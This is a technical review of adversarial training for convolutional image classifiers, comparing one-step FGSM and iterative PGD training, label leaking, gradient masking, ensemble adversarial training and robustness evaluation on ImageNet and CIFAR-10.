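# Adversarial training of convolutional networks: one-step or iterative attacks, from scratch or by fine-tuning

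## How adversarial training works and what has to be chosen

Adversarial training aims to make an image classifier harder to fool by training it on correctly labeled images that have been changed slightly to mislead it. Most of the research concerns convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and turn the filters' responses, layer by layer, into one score for each class. The numbers inside those filters and layers are called weights. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

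To lower the loss, the training program uses back-propagation to compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved a little. It can do the same for every pixel, so an attacker who knows the weights (a "white-box" attacker) can find out which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a strong network of its day, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A single gradient step that moved pixel values by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255, cut the network's accuracy by about half.

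*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this weakness to many small changes adding up. When a unit of the network multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the products, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. Even a small $\varepsilon$ can therefore change the sum a lot, since a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and training on it helps little. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the paper's network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training, 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two kinds of random noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

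The perturbation limit, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, in units of 1/255. The usual limit is 8, about 3% of the full range, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Some limit is necessary because the change must not alter the image's correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey. The limit is a crude measure of how different two images look, because moving a photograph sideways by one pixel usually exceeds a limit of 8, though nobody would notice the change.

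### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training into the form in which most later papers state it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct class, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $L$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging perturbation within the limit, for fixed weights. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average. If the inner maximum were near zero for some image, no attack within the limit, known or unknown, could succeed on it.

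Nobody computes that maximum exactly for a large network. An attack finds some harmful $\delta$, and the loss at that point is only a lower bound on the maximum. Training lowers the loss at the points the attack reaches, but whether the loss also falls everywhere else within the limit depends on the quality of the attack. Most of the dispute between one-step and iterative training is about this gap between the loss the attack finds and the true maximum.

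There is a second worry, about the outer step. When the weights move, the most damaging $\delta$ moves too, so it is not obvious that one may compute the gradient for the weights as if the altered image stood still. For smooth functions a classical result, Danskin's theorem, permits exactly that. Convolutional networks break its assumptions (their loss has kinks, and the attack only approximates the maximum), but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in training anyway. One update of adversarial training therefore goes as follows:

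1. Draw a batch of training images, 128 for instance.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run an attack on every image in the batch.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and move the weights one step downhill.
4. Draw the next batch and attack again from the beginning, because the weights have changed.

### One gradient step or several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full-size step:

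$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every pixel value by the full distance $\varepsilon$, up where more brightness raises the loss and down where it lowers it. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the limit would raise it more. FGSM also finds the worst case for logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers. On a deep network, it relies on the slope at the original image holding all the way to the limit, which is not guaranteed.

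Kurakin and colleagues replaced the one large bet with a series of small ones. Their basic iterative method repeats the FGSM step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

The clipping function keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255, setting any value outside that range to the nearest permitted one. One choice for the iterative attack is a step size of 1 and $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\varepsilon)$ steps, which gives ten steps when $\varepsilon = 8$. One-step and iterative attacks can both fail to fool the network on a given image. The literature still tends to call the resulting image an adversarial example, and training uses it either way.

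Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure with a random start. Before iterating, the attack adds a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value. "Projection" means moving a point to the nearest permitted one, which is just clipping when each pixel value has its own limit. "Descent" refers to descending on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. Mądry and colleagues used PGD-7 on CIFAR-10, with seven steps of 2 and a limit of 8. The steps total 14, so a pixel value can cross most of its permitted range of 16 or reverse direction when the gradient changes sign.

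The random start also lets a tester repeat the attack from many places. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. A one-step attack can also have a random start. After clipping, many pixels then change by less than the limit allows, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) contains a proof that the random start shortens the perturbation on average.

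A single pixel is enough to show what the extra steps buy. Let $d$ be the change to its value, with a limit of 8, and suppose that the loss is

$$L(d) = 29 - (d-3)^2.$$

At $d = 0$ the loss is 20 and rising, so the sign of the gradient is positive. A single step of 8 reaches $d = 8$, where the loss is $29 - 25 = 4$, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. If the attack instead takes four steps of 2, the first reaches $d = 2$, where the loss is 28 and the slope is still positive. The second reaches $d = 4$, where the loss is again 28 but the slope is negative, so the third step returns to $d = 2$ and the fourth to $d = 4$. The attack ends with a loss of 28, one below the maximum of 29 at $d = 3$.

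If the loss is instead $L(d) = 20 + d$, one step of 8 and four steps of 2 both reach 28, but the four steps take four times the computation. One step is therefore enough when the loss is nearly linear within the limit. Mądry and colleagues saw both situations in real networks. At small limits, FGSM found examples close to those of PGD and was a reasonable attack to train against, but at large limits, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

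### The choices

The most visible choice is the number and size of the attack's steps. In iterative training, these settings have hardly changed in nine years. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a perturbation limit of 8, while *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses ten steps of the same size with the same limit and describes its settings as common.

Another choice is the starting weights. They can be random, or they can come from a naturally trained network (one trained only on unaltered images) or a robustly trained network (one that has already been through adversarial training, perhaps on another task). Starting from random weights is called training from scratch, while starting from the weights of an already trained network is called adversarial fine-tuning. The phrase "original weights" is ambiguous because it can mean either a trained network's weights before retraining or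 the random weights that network had before any training.

The distinction between training from scratch and fine-tuning is not always sharp. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) began with random weights but used only clean images for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates, partly so that many experiments could share one partially trained network. It also tested delays of 20,000 and 40,000 updates. These longer delays changed accuracy on clean images by no more than 0.2% but lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%, which weakly suggests that training on clean images first can do harm. In contrast, *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) lists starting from a naturally trained network as one of two tricks that worked particularly well with a form of adversarial training that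 needs less computation.

Another choice is whether to make adversarial examples afresh throughout training or to store them. Goodfellow and colleagues renewed theirs continually, so that each one exploited the current version of the network. Attacking a network once and training on the stored images saves nearly all the computation the attack needs, but the images become outdated because they exploit weaknesses of weights that training soon changes. Examples that don't depend on the current weights have one advantage, which is that the network in training cannot weaken the attack that produces them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds examples made against other, already trained networks to the training data.

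The share of clean images in a batch varies widely between papers. The min-max formula includes only adversarial examples, and Mądry and colleagues trained on those alone. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and adversarial images equal weight in the loss. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and multiplied the loss on those by 0.3, which gave them about 23% of the total weight. They reported that this worked better on ImageNet than all-adversarial batches.

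The limit must also be chosen. It is usually fixed, but Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one fixed limit became robust only at that limit, so they drew a new one at random for every image, between 0 and 16. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well at smaller limits as at the one used in training. The results probably differ because Kurakin and colleagues trained with a single-step attack, which puts every altered image at the same distance from its original, while Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which also searches inside the permitted region.

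The last choice is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and its schedule. *Robust Alignment* starts at 0.1 and trains for 110 epochs (passes through the training set), cutting the rate tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 105. Stopping so soon after the first cut leaves little time for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy gradually falls on test images while still rising on training images. Fine-tuning normally uses a far lower rate. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses 0.1 for initial training and 0.001 for fine-tuning, presumably so that the first updates don't destroy what the weights learned in initial training.

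Experiments that compare fine-tuning with training from scratch often change the learning rate, the number of epochs and sometimes the share of clean images along with the starting weights, so a difference in the results may come from any of these.

### The cost

An ordinary update takes one forward pass, from the image to the loss, and one backward pass, from the loss to the gradients. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass of its own through the whole network. $K$ attack steps followed by one update of the weights therefore make

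$$K + 1$$

forward and backward passes where ordinary training makes one. PGD-7 costs about 8 times as much as ordinary training and FGSM about twice as much. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, likewise count an epoch of FGSM training as two ordinary epochs.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula and reports timings that can be used to check it. On CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, the network took 811 minutes to train in the ordinary way, 2,053 minutes with PGD-2 and 5,157 minutes with PGD-7. Subtracting 811 and dividing by the number of steps gives 621 minutes per step in both cases. Training time therefore rises linearly, but each step adds only about three quarters of the ordinary training time, and PGD-7 takes 6.4 times as long as ordinary training. This is probably because an attack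 needs gradients only for the pixels and can skip those for the weights. Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) imply that each step adds even less, roughly half the time of an ordinary epoch, so $K + 1$ is best treated as a cautious estimate.

More hardware does not remove the delay, because each attack step needs the perturbation from the previous step. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues instead reduces computation by using the same backward pass to get the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and reduces the number of epochs to compensate. On CIFAR-10, this took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for PGD-7, and gave about the same robust accuracy.

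The formula gives the compute for one update, so the total also depends on the number of updates. Over $E$ epochs, training on fresh examples takes about as much compute as $E(K+1)$ ordinary epochs. A stored set takes the equivalent of $K$ epochs to generate once, then 1 per epoch of training, or $E + K$ in total. With PGD-7 and 100 epochs, that is 107 instead of 800. Fine-tuning saves compute by keeping $E$ small. Ten epochs with PGD-10 take about as much as 110 ordinary epochs, while the 110-epoch schedule from scratch takes 1,210. This saving holds only if the starting network already exists, since otherwise its training has to be counted too.

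### Measuring the result

A trained network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified limit, and this figure depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and at a limit of 8 its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and weaker attacks give looser bounds.

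PGD itself can be weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found fault with its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and with the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction to follow. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to make PGD work again.

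Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a standard set of four attacks without settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halve them whenever progress stalls, then resume from the best point so far. One of these keeps the cross-entropy. The other climbs a loss based on

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiply every score by a thousand and the ratio stays the same, so extreme confidence no longer hides anything. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust if all four fail.

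Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%. The new loss lowered accuracy more than the adaptive steps did. Averaged over the models in one comparison, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD, 54.00% with adaptive steps alone, and 48.53% with adaptive steps and the new loss. This is substantial evidence against the idea that PGD is as strong as a gradient attack can be. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible.

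The zeroed gradients are a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples, so weak attacks fail even though such examples still exist. Some defences mask gradients because of how they are built, for instance because they change the input at random or use operations without a usable derivative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) catalogues the ways this happens. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranks gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks.

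Adversarial training can produce gradient masking unintentionally. In the one-pixel example with the curved loss, the one-step attack reached a loss of 4, although a loss of 29 was available three units away. One-step training uses only the 4. That value can be low because the network is robust or because its loss curves in a way that makes the attack overshoot, and the training loss doesn't show which is the case. Tramèr and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate minimum and found this kind of sharp curvature close to the images in networks trained with one-step attacks. Wong and colleagues call it catastrophic overfitting when robustness to iterative attacks suddenly vanishes during one-step training.

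A tester can look for gradient masking by comparing attacks. An attack should lower accuracy more when it takes more steps, and more when it uses the network's own gradients than when it uses another network's. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues passes both tests. On the second, its robust accuracy is 50.0% under PGD-7 on its own gradients and 64.2% under PGD-7 examples made against a separately trained copy. If examples made against another network lower accuracy more than the direct attack does, the network's gradients are probably misleading, and high accuracy under FGSM or PGD is then very weak evidence of robustness.

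## ImageNet, 2016 and 2017: one-step training that failed against iterative attacks

Until 2016, adversarial training had mostly been used on small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* applied it to ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each handling 32 images at a time. The network withstood one-step attacks almost completely but iterative attacks hardly at all, and other researchers took up to three years to work out why.

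The loss combined the clean and adversarial halves of each batch:

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{adv}} L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\Big),$$

with $m = 32$ images in a batch, $k = 16$ of them adversarial, and a relative weight of $\lambda = 0.3$ for those. The reason for mixing had to do with batch normalization, a component that rescales each filter's responses using their mean and variance over the current batch. Kurakin and colleagues recommended it for networks of this size and found it important that each batch contain both kinds of image. The random perturbation limits followed a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16 and stripped of its sign, so about 70% of them were below 8.

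They also compared several one-step attacks as sources of training images. FGSM raises the loss for the true label. A target-class attack instead picks some wrong class and moves the image towards it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The target can be a random class or the least likely class, the one the network gives the lowest probability for that image. After 90,000 updates, Kurakin and colleagues tested the candidates with FGSM at a limit of 16. Accuracy was 36.7% without adversarial training, 72.5% after training on random-class images, 72.2% after least-likely-class images and 83.2% after FGSM images. The last figure is higher than that network's 74.9% accuracy on clean images, a sign that something is wrong with the test. Training on random noise gave about 32%, slightly worse than no adversarial training.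 They chose the least-likely-class attack for their main experiments.

### Robust to one step but not to twenty

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the limit of the test attack at the head of each column.

| Test attack | Training | Clean | 2 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | ordinary | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One step, least likely class | adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
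| Iterative, least likely class | ordinary | 78.3 | 23.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative, least likely class | adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Iterative, true label | ordinary | 78.3 | 31.4 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Iterative, true label | adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and, at a limit of 16, raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. Accuracy under the iterative version of the same attack, which takes 20 steps of size 1 at that limit, rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the iterative attack on the true label. The 23% to 26% accuracy in those rows is not evidence of robustness, because the least-likely-class attack brings both networks below 2% within the same limit.

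In the one-step rows, the ordinary network is also more accurate at a limit of 16 than at 8, which is odd because a larger limit should let an attack do at least as much damage. A single large step evidently overshoots on some images even when the network has had no adversarial training.

Larger networks did better. With two more Inception blocks (groups of layers), adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 0.8, and accuracy under the one-step attack at a limit of 16 was 74.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of filters in every layer from half to twice the usual number. In the widest adversarially trained networks, accuracy on one-step examples was close to clean accuracy. Accuracy under iterative attacks also tended to increase with width, but it stayed far below clean accuracy in every network they had the resources to train.

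The choice of how many clean images to keep in each batch also relied on tests with one-step attacks. Making all 32 images in the batch adversarial, instead of 16, raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 75.4% to 75.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3%, so an even mix looked better. The comparison did not include iterative attacks, for which the mix later turned out to matter a great deal.

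### Why iterative examples did not help

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, significantly reduced accuracy on clean images, and did not make the networks robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with iterative training on CIFAR-10 the following year, but it remained unclear whether ImageNet was too hard or the earlier training method was flawed.

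One difference was the random start, which the iterative attack of 2016 lacked. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added it and trained Inception v3 on equal parts clean and PGD images, which took about six days on 50 machines. The random start was not enough, since accuracy under their strongest white-box attack at a limit of 16 was 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the one-step network of 2016. They reported 27.9% after adding a penalty for giving different scores to the clean and adversarial versions of an image, but that gain disappeared under longer attacks. When Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a network with the original settings, its accuracy was 38.1% under PGD with 10 steps and 2.1% with 2,000.

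Training without clean images did work. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-152 only on adversarial images from a 30-step PGD attack. At a perturbation limit of 16, its accuracy was 52.5% under 10 steps of PGD and 39.2% under 2,000. These attacks aim for a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to withstand than attacks that succeed by causing any error. Training took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors, and accuracy on clean images was 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

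Xie and Yuille then isolated the cause by keeping the network and the 30-step attack and adding the clean version of every image back into the batch. Accuracy under a 2,000-step attack fell from 39.2% to 20.9%. When training used a five-step attack, accuracy was about 36% without clean images and about zero with them. Their explanation is that clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances inside the network, so batch normalization over a mixed batch computes statistics that suit neither. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same mismatch between two smaller networks, one trained on clean ImageNet images and the other on adversarial ones.

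The decisive test kept the clean images in training and changed only the normalization. Accuracy against a 2,000-step attack was 38.3% with separate normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images, and 39.0% with normalization that treats each image on its own. Clean images therefore did little harm in themselves. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) also separates the statistics, but does so to raise clean accuracy by training on both kinds of image. Network size mattered less, and going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy.

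This probably explains much of the failure in 2016, since the recommended recipe combined batch normalization with mixed batches. It may not explain all of it, because Xie and Yuille found that mixed batches did no such damage at a limit of 8, and most of the limits in the 2016 experiments were smaller. Xie and Yuille also gave adversarial images half the weight in the loss, about twice their share in 2016.

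### Label leaking

The network trained on FGSM images had a clean accuracy of 76.6% at the end of training. On FGSM images at a limit of 8 its accuracy was 88.7%. At least 12 of every 100 test images must therefore have changed from wrong to right when the "attack" altered them. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking and explained it as follows:

1. FGSM needs the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixel values depends on that label.
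2. In training, the network receives the pattern together with the same label. One step produces a simple and predictable pattern, and filters that respond to it lower the loss.
3. In testing, FGSM again uses the true label. The pattern then gives away the answer, even for an image that the network gets wrong when it is clean.

A least-likely-class attack uses only the image and the weights, so its pattern can't contain anything about the true label that the network couldn't already have found in the clean image. The network trained and tested with this attack had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and, as expected, a lower accuracy of 73.4% at a limit of 8. Iterative attacks didn't cause label leaking either, even with the true label, presumably because their patterns vary more. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM. One can, for example, replace the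 true label with the network's own prediction. They also found label leaking in the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, but only on 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

The second step in this explanation requires FGSM images in training, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) reports the effect without them. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with least-likely-class images, so the training attack never used a true label. The network's accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images at a limit of 16.

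To find the reason, Na and colleagues measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version. In a 20-layer network, the correlation became slightly negative when the step was between about 1 and 3. A negative correlation means that moving further in the original direction now lowers the loss, as in the one-pixel example with the curved loss. Under this explanation, the network need not recognize any pattern, because the step overshoots and moves the image deeper into its correct class. They also found that the gradients at FGSM and least-likely-class images are similar, which would explain why training on one affects the other.

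Both mechanisms may be at work, but training with an attack that doesn't use the true label fixes the problem only if the pattern gives the label away. If the loss has become curved around the images, such an attack just makes the problem harder to see. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) rejects the advice on training for another reason, and uses FGSM because it did more damage to every network tested than the random-class and least-likely-class attacks. But the damage a one-step attack does is a poor guide to its value for training. In the experiments of *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), one-step training without a random start gave high accuracy under FGSM and zero under a seven-step attack.

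### How one-step training rewards a weak attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* turned the suspicion about curvature into an argument about what one-step training minimizes. At the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described,

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

so the single step misses harmful perturbations and the training loss is small anyway. The argument shows only that such weights exist and that the training loss gives no reason to prefer robust ones. Whether training really arrives at them has to be measured.

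Tramèr and colleagues compared one-step and iterative attacks on 1,000 test images, using an ordinary Inception v3 and the adversarially trained one of 2016. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary model and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The similarity between the two attacks' directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients were on average larger after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat near the images, which would have been a kind of robustness.

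They also tried the perturbations on other networks. On Inception v4, which had no defence, one-step examples made against an ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2%, and those made against the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. Training had therefore made the attack itself weaker. If it had only made the network resistant to a certain kind of perturbation, the examples would have stayed just as harmful to other networks.

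A new attack first moves every pixel value by 8 in a random direction, then computes the gradient and takes a step of 8 along its sign, so the total change stays within 16. It reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2% with a single gradient computation. Two gradient steps of 8 reduced it only to 41.7%, so a random first step worked better against this network than one that followed the gradient. On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps were more effective, as is usual, reducing accuracy to 13.7%, compared with 20.0% for the new attack.

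*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) traces the problem to the first stage of training, when the network overfits to one-step examples. Its remedy is scheduled dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Tramèr and colleagues had already found on MNIST that randomly dropping input pixels limited the problem in one of their networks but did little for the others.

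### Examples from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training removes this incentive for part of the data, because the network in training cannot weaken examples made against other networks. Tramèr and colleagues took two or three naturally trained networks and kept their weights fixed. For each batch, they chose one network at random from these and the network in training, made one-step least-likely-class examples against it, and replaced half of the batch with them. The incentive remains when the examples are made with the training network's own gradients, which happened in a third of batches with two fixed networks and a quarter with three.

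The aim was robustness to transferred attacks, in which an attacker without access to the network's weights makes examples on another network and uses them against this one. Kurakin and colleagues had thought their network fairly safe from such attacks. Only 13% of the iterative least-likely-class examples that fooled one Inception v3 also fooled a second copy trained from different random weights. The figure for FGSM examples was 56%, however, and the network's apparent robustness to these was misleading. Tramèr and colleagues found that its accuracy was 73.4% on one-step examples made against itself but 63.7% on examples made against Inception v4, a sign of gradient masking.

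The next table gives accuracy in percent at a limit of 16. For the last column, Tramèr and colleagues made 20 attacks on networks not used in training and counted the most harmful one. Inception-ResNet v2 is larger than Inception v3.

| Network | Training | Clean | Own one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3 | one-step | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
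| Inception v3 | ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | ordinary | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | one-step | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | ensemble, two fixed networks | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

Ensemble training raised accuracy against transferred attacks by about 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points. The third fixed network added almost nothing, which suggests that generating examples separately from the network being trained matters more than the variety of examples. The one-step attack also became stronger. The loss it reached rose from 7% of the iterative attack's loss to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three, close to the 19% it reached on the ordinary network.

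The method failed against white-box iterative attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged. Kannan and colleagues later measured 1.3% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the 1.5% of the 2016 network. The method helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 at smaller limits. Na and colleagues found that at a limit of 4, ensemble training raised accuracy under an iterative attack from 9.2% to 21.1%. They reached 33.4% by training on iterative examples made against a fixed, adversarially trained network.

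The method at first looked very good against transferred attacks. The Inception-ResNet v2 model came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy on deliberately easy images, and most of the final entries built on it. The competition averaged scores over all submitted attacks, which hid large differences. The eventual winner, a denoising method, averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Xie and colleagues later tested the winner against the competition's five best attacks, at a limit of 32, and counted an image as correct only if it was classified correctly under all five. The winner's accuracy was 0.04%, compared with 43.1% for their own ResNet-152, which was trained on iterative examples.

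Tramèr and colleagues had proved a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, provided these are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Kannan and colleagues found an attack that violated this condition by making iterative examples against a network trained on iterative examples. It reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%, slightly below the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 in the original tests. Their explanation is that examples made against more robust networks transfer better, and that the earlier test attacks all came from networks trained with at most one or two attack steps.

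## CIFAR-10, 2017: iterative training from scratch

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues had gained nothing from training on iterative examples and thought that their networks might be too small. Mądry and colleagues examined both the attack and the network size on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and a wide version with ten times as many filters in most layers, up to 640. They trained both networks from random weights on images that were randomly cropped and mirrored, then altered with PGD-7 at a limit of 8 and a step size of 2.

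For comparison, they trained the same two networks on clean images and on FGSM images. The table shows the percent accuracy of all six trained networks on test images. The PGD test takes 20 steps of size 2. The last column shows the average loss on the training images, which are clean, FGSM or PGD images depending on the row.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
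| natural | narrow | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 0.0036 |
| natural | wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 | 0.0037 |
| FGSM | narrow | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0056 |
| PGD | narrow | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 | 1.11 |
| PGD | wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 0.0218 |

### Why FGSM training failed

The wide FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but no PGD images. After natural training, the wide network had classified 3.5% of PGD images correctly. The FGSM-trained network's training loss was about a quarter of the PGD-trained network's, so choosing by training loss alone would have selected the network that failed against PGD.

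Mądry and colleagues blamed the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. For given weights, FGSM generates only one version of each image, so a network can learn to classify that version correctly but no others within the limit. They called this label leaking, and the higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones (95.1% against 90.3%) is consistent with it. PGD examples vary much more because each image gets a new random start every time it comes up in training.

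The complete failure may apply only to the end of training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint from FGSM training had 40% to 43% accuracy under several stronger attacks. After a sudden loss of accuracy called catastrophic overfitting, the last checkpoint had less than 2% under all of them.

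### Width and the price of robustness

Widening the FGSM-trained networks did not improve their accuracy under PGD. With PGD training, the wide network was 7.9 points more accurate than the narrow one on clean images and 2.1 points more accurate under PGD. The training loss changed far more, from 1.11 for the narrow network to 0.0218 for the wide one. On attacked training images, these losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 33% and about 98% for the correct class.

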